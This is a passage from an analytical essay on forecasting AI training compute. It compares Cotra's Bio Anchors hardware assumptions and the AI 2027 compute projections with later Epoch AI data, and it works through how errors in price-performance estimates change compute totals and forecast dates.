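The supply-side method has the opposite weakness, since chip makers will not produce 60 million H100-equivalents a year unless somebody can pay for them. It also requires an estimate of the developer's share of the world's chips, which depends on fundraising and competition, and few developers publish how many chips they use. Its advantage is that factories and packaging lines take years to build, so forecasters can estimate chip supply some years ahead. Nobody has plans for factories decades from now, so forecasts for those dates may have only a trend in FLOP per dollar to rely on.

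### Cotra's hardware assumptions

Cotra wanted to estimate when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with the human brain, a human lifetime and evolution. She then projected how much a developer could afford in each later year:

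affordable effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency.

| Quantity | Assumed trend | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1 to 2 million times the starting level |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
| Computation needed for the same result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Between 10 and 100,000 times less |

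When Cotra posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, she put most of her effort into the distribution for the amount of computation required, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the three trends in the table.

According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, which goes through the report's hardware assumptions, Cotra took utilisation to be about one third. She modelled each trend as a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it nears a limit. In the usual form of such a curve,

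growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − current level / limit).

A summary posted in reply to the *Draft report on AI timelines* puts the limit on gains in FLOP per dollar at 2 million-fold and calls it "very unstable". The median date for transformative AI hardly depends on this limit. *Biological Anchors* gives the report's main result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Between 2020 and 2052, FLOP per dollar doubles about 13 times, a gain of roughly 7,000-fold. That is less than 1% of the limit, so by the formula above growth has slowed by less than 1%. The limit matters for the late dates, because if the doublings continued until 2100, the gain would be about 4 billion-fold, some 2,000 times what Cotra allowed.

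The limit on spending takes effect much earlier. A budget of $1 billion that doubles every two years reaches $200 billion, or very roughly 1% of American GDP, around 2040. After that it can grow only as fast as the economy, whose growth Cotra put at 3% a year. Physical compute for the largest run therefore grows about 1.9-fold a year at first and less than 1.4-fold later. Nearly all of the later growth comes from price-performance, so an error in its 2.5-year doubling time would matter most then.

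Cotra also worked out where the hardware gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the parts of a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including lower precision and faster links | 6 |
| Research costs spread over longer-lived designs | 2 |
| Lower sale prices once progress slows | 2 |
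| Larger production volumes, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

A doubling every 2.5 years would give a 256-fold improvement in 20 years, so this list supports a slightly longer doubling time of 2.8 years. The last three factors mostly depend on chips getting cheaper as designs change less often. So far, though, a new design has come out every year or two, and NVIDIA has kept a margin of about 75%. Those savings remain possible, but they have contributed little to the price-performance gains since 2020.

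### How Cotra's assumptions compare with later data

Cotra's assumed doubling time of 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, which almost exactly matches the trend in 32-bit throughput per dollar for all GPUs from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI's later measurements for AI hardware are higher, at 36% a year for leading clusters since 2019 and about 49% for the average purchase between 2023 and 2025. Over five years, Cotra's rate gives a 4-fold gain and these higher rates give 4.7-fold to 7.3-fold gains, so the gain under her assumption is too low by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

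That is a good result for a five-year forecast but a weak test of the assumption, because Cotra needed an average rate over many decades. The measured rates also include gains that developers cannot repeat indefinitely, such as the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

The starting level is harder to judge because it depends on the price used. Cotra's model gave 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2025. At the one-third utilisation she assumed, an H100 that costs $50,000 installed and lasts four years delivers about 8 × 10^17, twice her figure, and Blackwell chips deliver more. But a developer who rented an H100 at $2.74 an hour, the going rate in October 2026, would get about 4.4 × 10^17. Her figure was therefore too low for hardware owners but close to right for renters, before any adjustment for inflation since 2020.

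The largest error was elsewhere. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the report, draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's later figures with the growth rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson had used. Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI systems speeding up AI research.

| Annual growth factor | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
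| Physical training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the 2.8, which is lower than Epoch AI's figure partly because neither Cotra nor Davidson allowed for longer training runs. Their rates for spending and FLOP per dollar were both fairly close.

Compounded over five years, the two rates for effective compute differ by a factor of about 230. This is the product of a factor of roughly 65 from algorithmic efficiency and 3.6 from physical compute. The price-performance error accounts for only part of the physical compute difference, a factor of at most 1.8.

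Cotra based the algorithmic rate largely on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on a task as broad as transformative AI. The retrospective argues that progress was instead faster at the frontier, because by 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra said in the report that she had spent less time on the algorithmic rate than on any other component.

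The median date has moved a long way since 2020, mostly for reasons unrelated to hardware prices. Cotra shortened her own median to 2040 in 2022. Davidson's extension moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043, because faster research brings forward every later step. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Those rates change spending, hardware, run length and algorithms at once, so the 13-year shift doesn't measure the effect of any one of them. The sizes of the errors suggest that most of the shift came from algorithms.

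The retrospective quotes a related criticism from Marius Hobbhahn, that Cotra entered the hardware doubling time and the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges. Her model could therefore produce a wide range of dates, because the amount of computation required was uncertain, and still understate the uncertainty about how soon that computation would be affordable. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median of many forecasters in 2026.

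### AI 2027's compute forecast

Dean had a much shorter period to forecast, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. His main projections are as follows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average throughput per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New H100-equivalents (millions) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
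| Total H100-equivalents at year end (millions) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Total cost of ownership per H100-equivalent | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The third row is the product of the first two. The fourth row adds each year's production to the previous total, with small differences due to rounding or retired chips. Dean summarises the fourth row's growth as 2.25-fold a year.

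To forecast chip area, Dean looked for the slowest step in production. Wafer production was unlikely to limit output before 2028, because in 2023 AI chips had used at most 3% of the production lines of TSMC's two most advanced processes. The tighter limits were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Suppliers had expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024 and were planning for about 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean expected them to beat their plans and double capacity every year. He then divided by 1.2 to account for the growing difficulty of making each chip, which gave growth in chip area of roughly 1.65-fold a year.

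He projected throughput per unit of area by extending a historical trend from Epoch AI of 1.35-fold growth a year. That trend seems to describe throughput per chip, which also rises when chips get larger. He raised the 2027 value from 2.2 to 2.4 because he expected AI systems to help design specialised inference chips by then.

### The estimate for Rubin

Dean checked the estimate of 1.35-fold growth a year against NVIDIA's product plans. He put the H100 at 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 at 2.5 × 10^15 and Rubin at 6 × 10^15. He attributed Rubin's improvement over the B200 to a larger chip (1.2-fold), a newer manufacturing process (1.7-fold) and other changes (1.1-fold). These factors multiply to 2.24, which would put Rubin at 5.6 × 10^15 instead of 6 × 10^15. He divided Rubin's gain over the H100 by a 2.4-fold increase in area and got growth of 1.36-fold a year. The lower figure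 for Rubin would give 1.33, which hardly affects his conclusion.

Whether Rubin met Dean's estimate depends on the number format. The rents that Nishball and colleagues calculated for Rubin imply that NVIDIA rates it at about 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, nearly four times the B300's rate. Rubin has two large dies, as the B200 does, and its manufacturing process fits only about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area, so NVIDIA must have got much of the 8-bit gain by giving more of the chip to short formats. The H100 runs 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit rate, but Rubin probably runs it at a smaller fraction, around 4 to 5 × 10^15 operations per second, which would make Dean's estimate too high.

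Dean's estimate was too low when measured by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which he uses to count H100-equivalents. Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 at its 8-bit rate and so counts as 8.9 H100s, while Dean's 16-bit figure would make it 6.

Measured training speed lies between these two results. In CoreWeave's tests, Rubins were 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as GB200s, and Dean had predicted 2.4 times. His forecast of the timing was also good. He expected mass production in late 2026, and Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA had begun shipping Rubin by that autumn but recorded no sales of it in the quarter ending in July.

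### From world production to one training run

Dean projected that the leading developer's share of the world's chips would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, or about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with the 2.25-fold annual growth in total chips, this would multiply the developer's compute by 3.4 a year and by 40 over three years.

The growth in leading developers' share of the world's chips is the least certain part of the forecast, and it cannot continue for long. At 1.5-fold a year, a developer with 20% of the world's chips would have all of them in four years. In Dean's projections, the combined share of the leading American developers and China's AI effort rises from about 23% to 77% by 2027, so most of the possible gain from concentration will have occurred by then.

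His next-to-last step gives the number of chips in each training run. For Agent-2, a fictional model in the scenario that trains from April 2026 to March 2027, the calculation is:

1. The world has 38 million H100-equivalents on average during the run.
2. The developer uses 14% of them, or 5.3 million.
3. It devotes 36% of those to training, or 1.9 million.
4. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 30% utilisation, these do 5.7 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s.
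5. Twelve months contain 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

Dean rounds this to 2 × 10^28. He gives utilisation as 40% in one graph and 30% in the table of compute budgets. The totals for his training runs fit 30% better, since 40% would raise Agent-2's total to 2.4 × 10^28.

Rounding has a larger effect on the apparent growth rate. Agent-0 finishes in May 2025 with a stated 10^27 FLOP. Agent-2 uses 20 times as much 22 months later, so compute grows 5.1-fold a year. The same five steps give about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Agent-0, and growth falls to 3.9-fold a year.

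### Where the forecast uses a cost figure

Dean uses price-performance only to estimate the cost of the compute he projects, and his rates vary. He has FLOP per dollar improving 1.4-fold a year in one place and 1.5-fold in another. In his main table, the cost per H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 to $15,000 over four years, an improvement of 1.35-fold a year. In the last two of those years it falls from $25,000 to $15,000, or 1.29-fold a year. He also says that if compute grows 3.4-fold a year and FLOP per dollar improves 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.4-fold a year. The correct figure is 2.3-fold, and growth of 2.4-fold would require FLOP per dollar to improve 1.4-fold. Over three years, this difference changes projected spending by nearly a fifth.

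The inconsistency affects how believable his projection of compute is, because a developer that has to pay more per chip than he assumed may not reach a 20% share. It doesn't change the projection itself, which doesn't depend on costs.

### The record since April 2025

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that newly sold computing power was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The comparable row in Dean's projection is new H100-equivalents, which rises from 5 million in 2024 to 25 million in 2026, or 2.2-fold a year. Actual production therefore grew somewhat faster than he projected, a difference that compounds to about 25% over two years.

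| Measure | Dean's projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in new capacity, 2024 to 2026 | 2.2-fold a year | about 2.5-fold a year |
| Growth in total capacity, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | about 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| AI data-centre power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| Power per H100-equivalent, 2025 | 750 W | about 1,570 W at one large site |
| Cost per H100-equivalent, 2025 | $25,000 | about $50,000 at the same site |

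In January 2026, Epoch AI reported in a *Data Insights* headline that global computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The October figure is slower, at a doubling every nine months, partly because it describes new capacity rather than total capacity. New capacity also grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 went on sale and demand for chatbots took off, so a trend that includes that year will be steeper. Epoch AI finds some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Rubin.

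In arriving at 2.23, Dean seems to have overestimated growth in throughput per unit of chip area and underestimated growth in the area produced. He projected that the average chip made in 2025 would have 1.22 times the H100's throughput per unit of area. The B200, one of that year's best chips, reaches only about 1.14 times in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. If throughput per unit of area grew more slowly than he expected and total capacity grew faster, the area of chips produced must have grown by well over 1.65-fold a year. Suppliers may have come close to the doubling he started from before he lowered his estimate to allow for difficulty.

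The last three rows of the table are weaker evidence because two of them rely on one site. Epoch AI puts the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 GW and $35 billion. That works out to 1,570 watts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent, twice what Dean expected for 2025. The capital cost includes buildings and electrical equipment that will outlast the chips, and other sites may be cheaper.

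The figure for worldwide power, about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026, comes from *Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about European AI policy that builds on the *AI 2027* forecast. If every site needed as much power per chip as New Carlisle, 30 GW would run about 19 million H100-equivalents, close to Dean's 18 million. So he may have been right about the amount of compute but underestimated the power it would take.

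Dean's cost projection also looks low compared with rents. He projected that the leading developer would use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 at a cost of $30 billion, or $0.86 an hour for each. Another of his tables gives the year's cost as $40 billion, or $1.14 an hour. The GB300 rent that Nishball and colleagues used in 2026, about $0.70 an hour per petaFLOP/s of 8-bit throughput, is equivalent to $1.39 an hour for an H100. Older H100s rented for $2 to $4.50 an hour, depending on the month and the seller. A developer renting its chips in 2026 therefore paid at least 20% more for computation than Dean projected, and probably more than that.

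Dean's forecasts of training runs are difficult to check because developers seldom publish how much compute they use. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the size of Agent-0 and an eighth of the 4 × 10^27 FLOP that Dean gave Agent-1, which was to finish training in February 2026. Companies may well have done larger runs that outsiders cannot measure. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, so the growth rate in Dean's table is consistent with past growth.

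The five largest American cloud and technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This fits Dean's expectation that large owners would increase their share, but owners rent much of their capacity to others, so these figures are weak evidence of the share that any one developer uses.

### Constant growth and declining growth

Cotra's curve flattens only after many decades. Dean's growth rates are nearly constant, which is reasonable for a forecast that ends after three years. Over longer periods, the shape of the curve can matter more than the initial growth rate.

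In *Europe 2031*, growth in AI compute falls from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031. The table applies these growth rates to 30 GW of capacity and compares the result with constant growth. The values between 2.2 and 1.25 are illustrative and assume that each year's growth factor is 13% smaller than the last.

| Years after the start of 2026 | Constant growth of 2.2-fold | Growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold |
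|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 GW | 66 GW |
| 2 | 145 GW | 126 GW |
| 3 | 319 GW | 209 GW |
| 4 | 703 GW | 301 GW |
| 5 | 1,550 GW | 376 GW |

The declining path ends close to the scenario's estimate of 373 GW. The two paths differ by 15% after two years and by a factor of four after five. The two-year difference is smaller than the uncertainty in how many chips companies have sold, so two years of data would hardly be enough to distinguish the paths.

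The limited supply of lithography machines is a reason to prefer the second path. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and *Europe 2031* estimates, based on work by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, that there will be around 700 of them by 2031. If the machines made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 GW. If they spent half their time on AI chips, they could produce enough for 390 to 430 GW. Constant growth of 2.2-fold a year would need nearly twice what all the machines could make. Compute could still grow faster than power, because better chips can deliver more computation per gigawatt.

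The *AI 2027* team has also moved toward lower compute forecasts. *Europe 2031* says that the team estimated 435 GW by 2030 in a 2025 forecast, and that its own lower figure is in line with the team's forthcoming work. The AI Futures Project describes compute growth as slowing over time in its discussion of its later timelines model. Dean also expected a slowdown after 2027. He wrote that once AI chips take up a large part of TSMC's advanced production, their output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, so he reduced growth in chip production from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold.

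*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar result from the demand side. In its projection, the largest training systems grow about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028, or 2,000-fold in total, mostly because developers spend more. By 2028, such a system costs $140 billion and can train a model with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Continuing at that pace would require $770 billion by 2030, which the essay describes as unlikely unless AI becomes far more capable first. If spending stops rising, growth comes only from price-performance, which improves 1.4-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years instead of six.

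Price-performance might grow faster or slower than the assumed 1.4-fold a year during such a slowdown. If buyers stopped increasing their budgets, sellers would probably have to accept lower margins. Suppose that cut the full cost of a training system by 60%. Each dollar would then buy 2.5 times as much, equivalent to about 2.7 years of growth at the assumed rate, but the gain would happen only once. Chip companies also pay for research out of their sales, so flat sales could slow improvement in chips. This effect would come later than the fall in margins but could last much longer.

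Declining growth is therefore the better assumption for forecasts beyond about three years, whichever method the forecaster starts with. When the decline will begin is much less clear. With data up to 2023, a forecaster could have expected that year's sixfold growth to continue or to collapse, but it settled at 2.5-fold for at least two years.

### Counting the same gain twice

A forecast of effective compute is valid only if each improvement is counted in only one of its two terms, physical compute or algorithmic efficiency. Lower-precision number formats and faster kernels can easily be counted in both.

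In the GPT-3 benchmark described earlier, for example, 8-bit arithmetic and better software cut the H100-hours needed for the same training run by a factor of 2.3 during 2024. One analyst could reasonably record this as hardware progress, since each chip now delivers more operations per second, and another as algorithmic progress, since a developer can now train the same model on the same chips for less than half the cost. A forecaster who takes the hardware trend from the first analyst and the algorithmic trend from the second will count the gain twice, crediting developers with a 5.3-fold improvement instead of the actual 2.3-fold.

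The risk depends on how researchers measure algorithmic efficiency. The next table assumes the hardware term already uses achieved throughput per dollar in the fastest format.

| Improvement | Efficiency measured in FLOP | Measured in chip-hours on one type of chip | Measured in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method needs fewer operations | Counted once | Counted once | Counted once |
| 8-bit arithmetic replaces 16-bit | Counted once | Counted twice | Counted twice |
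| Faster kernels | Counted once | Counted twice | Counted twice |
| A new chip costs less per FLOP/s | Counted once | Counted once | Counted twice |

Measuring in FLOP avoids the problem, because the number of operations stays the same whether a chip does them in 8 bits or 16, and whether its kernels are fast or slow. Hernandez and Brown used this measure when they found that a 2019 network needed 44 times fewer training FLOP than AlexNet to perform equally well. Cotra counted lower precision as a hardware gain, within the factor of 6 for specialised chip design. Her algorithmic rate came mostly from Hernandez and Brown's FLOP count, so she seems to have counted the gain from lower precision only once.

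Her second source was harder to interpret. As the passage reprinted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, researchers had also found that software for a type of optimisation problem got faster on fixed hardware, with the solving time halving every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Better mathematics and better use of the processor both reduce solving time, so a forecaster who used that rate for AI and also allowed for rising utilisation would count part of the gain twice.

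The opposite mistake is to leave a gain out of both terms. A forecaster who fixes the hardware trend at 16 bits and measures algorithmic efficiency in FLOP omits the speed that developers gain by moving to 8 bits. In the benchmark, that move alone raised useful throughput by 46% in December 2024. If training at lower precision made a model slightly worse, though, the developer would need extra operations to make up for it, and these would appear as a small loss of algorithmic efficiency.

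Compute totals stated in different number formats also cause confusion. Dean describes the largest training runs of early 2027 as 2 × 10^28 FLOP at 16 bits, or 4 × 10^28 at 8 bits. Both figures describe the same chips running for the same time. Comparing the 8-bit figure with an older model's 16-bit total would make growth in compute look twice as large as it would with Dean's 16-bit figure.

Forecasters can also count price-performance gains twice. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute already includes the effect of cheaper chips, because developers bought compute at the prices of the time. Someone who extends that trend and then multiplies by 1.4 a year for better hardware will overstate compute by a factor of 2.7 after three years.

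## How estimation errors change compute totals and dates

Errors in price-performance estimates range from about 12%, for kernel times on an unfamiliar GPU, to a factor of two or more when an analyst uses the wrong measure of price. Each error changes a forecast of training compute by the same proportion. The resulting shift in a forecast date depends on how fast compute is growing.

### Errors in the level

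Suppose the largest training run uses *C*₀ FLOP today and this amount grows by a factor of *g* each year. It reaches a threshold *T* after *t* years, where

*C*₀ × *g*^*t* = *T*, so *t* = ln(*T* / *C*₀) / ln *g*.

If the forecaster has overestimated price-performance by a constant factor *f*, the true starting point is *C*₀ / *f*, and the threshold arrives later by

delay = ln *f* / ln *g*.

An underestimate brings the date forward by the same amount. If growth stays constant, the delay is the same for near and distant thresholds, because the threshold doesn't appear in the formula.

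Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends a trend of 4.6-fold growth a year. At that rate, a twofold error shifts a projected date by ln 2 / ln 4.6 ≈ 0.45 years, or about 5.5 months. If spending stopped growing and only price-performance improved, at 1.4-fold a year, the same error would shift the date by about two years. The middle column of the table uses the growth in total AI computing capacity in the year to mid-2026.

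| Error in price-performance | Compute grows 4.6-fold a year | 2.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| 40% | 2.6 months | 4.2 months | 1 year |
| Twofold | 5.5 months | 8.7 months | 2.1 years |
| Threefold | 8.6 months | 14 months | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold | 18 months | 2.4 years | 6.8 years |

The table also shows roughly how much forecasts gain from better measurements. Cutting an estimation error from 40% to 12% reduces the error in a forecast date by less than two months while compute grows 4.6-fold a year, and by eight months if budgets are flat.

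For a threshold in effective compute, *g* includes algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold a year with flat budgets, and a twofold hardware error shifts the date by only about six months. This assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast if compute grew much more slowly, which is doubtful if researchers need that compute for experiments.

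### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the growth rate starts small and compounds. If price-performance doubles every *T*₁ years and the forecaster assumes *T*₂, the estimate after *t* years is wrong by a factor of

2^(*t*/*T*₁ − *t*/*T*₂).

Epoch AI recently estimated that compute per dollar for the average purchase doubles every 1.7 years, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years. The shorter doubling time gives 1.9 times as much compute per dollar after five years, 3.7 times after ten and 14 times after twenty. A twofold error in the starting level therefore matters more than the disagreement about doubling times for the first 5.3 years, and less after that.

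Even a single source leaves a wide range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth runs from 36% to 66%, and projections from the two ends differ by a factor of 2.7 after five years and 7.3 after ten.

The effect of an estimation error on a date depends on how much of the growth in compute comes from price-performance. The next table shows how long compute takes to grow 1,000-fold.

| Annual growth in spending | Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years | Every 2.5 years | Difference |
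|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.6 years | 5.0 years | 5 months |
| None | 16.9 years | 24.9 years | 8 years |

Estimation errors affect forecasts of AI capabilities in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If time horizons doubled every 218 days, a model would reach a one-month horizon after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. A twofold error in the 39-minute estimate would move that date by 218 days, while a doubling time 25% longer would delay it by 1.2 years.

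The growth rate of training compute is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes two outliers, the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the recent growth rate from 4.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.8 to 4.1). A 1,000-fold increase would then take 5.8 years instead of 4.5. Including the two systems would therefore delay the projected date by 15 months, nearly three times as much as a twofold error in price-performance would shift it.

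### Combining several errors

A forecast of training compute multiplies several estimates, so their errors multiply too. Suppose spending could be wrong by a factor of 2, utilisation by 1.5, price-performance by 1.4 and the length of the run by 1.3. If all four errors were in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of about 5.5.

Independent errors partly offset one another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the usual rule for adding independent errors applies:

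ln *F* = √((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + (ln *f*₃)² + …).

This gives a combined factor *F* of about 2.5, equivalent to seven months of growth at 4.6-fold per year. Knowing price-performance exactly would reduce the factor only to 2.3, because spending is much more uncertain.

The rule fails when errors have a common cause. If an analyst estimates the prices of 24 chips, each with an independent error of about 30%, the simple average will be off by roughly 30% / √24, or 6%. If the analyst has misjudged a discount that applies to every chip, the average is off by the full 30%. In general, when each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*,

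error of the average = error of one estimate × √(1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*)).

If the errors in the chip prices have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 24 prices is off by about 17%, and adding more chips cannot bring that error below 16%.

Even independent price errors don't cancel well in Epoch AI's sales series, because two chips accounted for 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Averaging prices weighted by spending therefore reduces error only as much as a simple average of fewer than three chips would, so independent errors of 30% leave the average off by about 18%. An error that is shared by all chips and constant over time biases the level but not the growth rate.

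Some errors offset each other because of how analysts define the quantities. In its 2025 projection, Epoch AI gives the H100 a peak of 990 to 1,979 teraFLOP/s, depending on whether developers train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and a utilisation of 20% to 60%. Combining the two lowest values gives about 200 useful teraFLOP/s, and combining the two highest gives about 1,190, a sixfold range. In the H100 training runs described earlier, useful throughput ranged only from 340 to 780 teraFLOP/s, partly because utilisation is lower when the peak is higher. Epoch AI notes that its central estimate could represent 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation or 8-bit at 25%.

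Level and growth can also depend on each other. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from 2023, assumes that a GPU stays in use for 1.2 / (*r* + 0.1) years, where *r* is the annual growth in throughput. Raising *r* from 30% to 50% shortens the GPU's life from three years to two, so a dollar initially buys a third less computation, and the faster growth takes nearly three years to make up the difference. A forecaster who changed the growth rate without changing the lifetime would miss the early loss.

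### Epoch AI's projection of model counts

Epoch AI's 2025 projection is a useful test of how much price-performance matters because it includes a sensitivity analysis. It estimates how many "notable" AI models will exceed various amounts of training compute, a question that matters for laws that regulate models above a threshold. Notable models include those with record performance, many citations or wide use. The method is as follows:

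1. Multiply investment in the largest training run by hardware price-performance and the length of the run. This gives the compute of the largest run in each year.
2. Take the distribution of training compute among models from 2010 to 2024, relative to the largest run, and adjust it for the expected number of models near the frontier.
3. Estimate the total number of notable models in each year, draw that many from the distribution, and count those above the threshold.

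The projection therefore has six inputs. Epoch AI varied three of them to create three scenarios.

| In 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Result: models above 10^26 FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

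The other three inputs (price-performance, the length of runs and the shape of the distribution) have the same ranges in all the scenarios. Price-performance grows 1.3-fold a year in the median case, because chip performance grows 1.4-fold and chip prices also rise. Runs start at 100 days and at first lengthen by about 13% a year.

In its sensitivity analysis, Epoch AI varied one input at a time between its extremes and recorded how the number of models above 10^26 FLOP changed. The total number of models and the distribution of compute had large effects throughout, while investment had a smaller but still significant effect. Epoch AI calls hardware efficiency and run length "unimportant", because its uncertainty about them spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030.

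That conclusion holds for the model counts but only partly for compute totals, because the investment scenarios in the table differ by a factor of 33, not 300. The effect on dates depends on the logarithm of these factors. On that scale, a factor of 10 is about two-thirds as large as a factor of 33, and a factor of 3 is about one-third as large. Hardware and run length would therefore still matter, though less than investment.

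The number of models above a threshold also responds weakly to compute. By 2030, the largest runs in every scenario are far above 10^26 FLOP, and the other models are spread over several orders of magnitude. Doubling everyone's compute would double the size of the largest run, but it would add to the count only the models that were between half the threshold and the threshold. Results for higher thresholds are more sensitive because they depend on the largest runs. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median scenario and 2029 in the conservative scenario.

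In addition, Epoch AI's method partly hides errors in price-performance. It did not fit the past growth of investment to cost data. Instead, it divided the growth of training compute by the growth of price-performance and run length:

4.6 / (1.3 × 1.13) ≈ 3.1-fold a year.

If price-performance had really grown 1.49-fold a year, dividing compute growth by that figure would give investment growth of 2.7-fold a year, and the product of the two would still be 4.6. An error in the past growth of price-performance therefore changes projected spending but not projected compute, as long as both trends continue.

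When a forecaster sets a budget in dollars, an error in the growth rate of price-performance changes how much compute that budget buys. Epoch AI reduced its median estimate of the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion because the total power demand looked too high. With a $200 billion budget, price-performance growth of 1.49-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold would give about twice as much compute after five years.

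Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across four compute thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. But these tests extended the trend in training compute instead of deriving it from investment and hardware, so they provide little evidence about the price-performance input.

### Longer horizons and flat budgets

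Price-performance matters far more under Epoch AI's assumptions for the years after 2030. In the median scenario, investment growth falls to 20% a year, while price-performance keeps growing 1.3-fold a year. If training runs stop getting longer, compute grows 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56-fold a year.

| | Annual growth in compute | Share of growth from price-performance | Delay from a twofold error |
|---|---|---|---|
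| Trend up to 2030 | 4.6-fold | 17% | 5.5 months |
| Median scenario after 2030 | 1.56-fold | 59% | 19 months |
| Flat spending | 1.3-fold | 100% | 2.6 years |

The third column compares logarithms: ln 1.3 / ln 4.6 is 17%.

A longer forecast often includes both fast and slow growth. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year for four years and then only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year, it reaches 100 times its starting level after 3.0 years and 100,000 times after 20.1 years. If price-performance instead grows 1.3-fold a year throughout and spending follows the same path, compute reaches these levels after 3.2 and 25.7 years. The same error therefore shifts the nearer date by two months and the distant one by more than five years.

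How soon errors in price-performance matter depends on when growth in spending slows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps and wait for results. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and energy will probably continue until 2030, though a change in investor sentiment could break the trend. Under either view, a rough price-performance figure is good enough for a 2028 forecast, but not for a 2040 forecast, because growth in spending would almost certainly have slowed by then.

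### When spending changes the price

These calculations treat spending and price-performance as separate inputs, but as the rents of 2026 showed, higher spending can raise prices.

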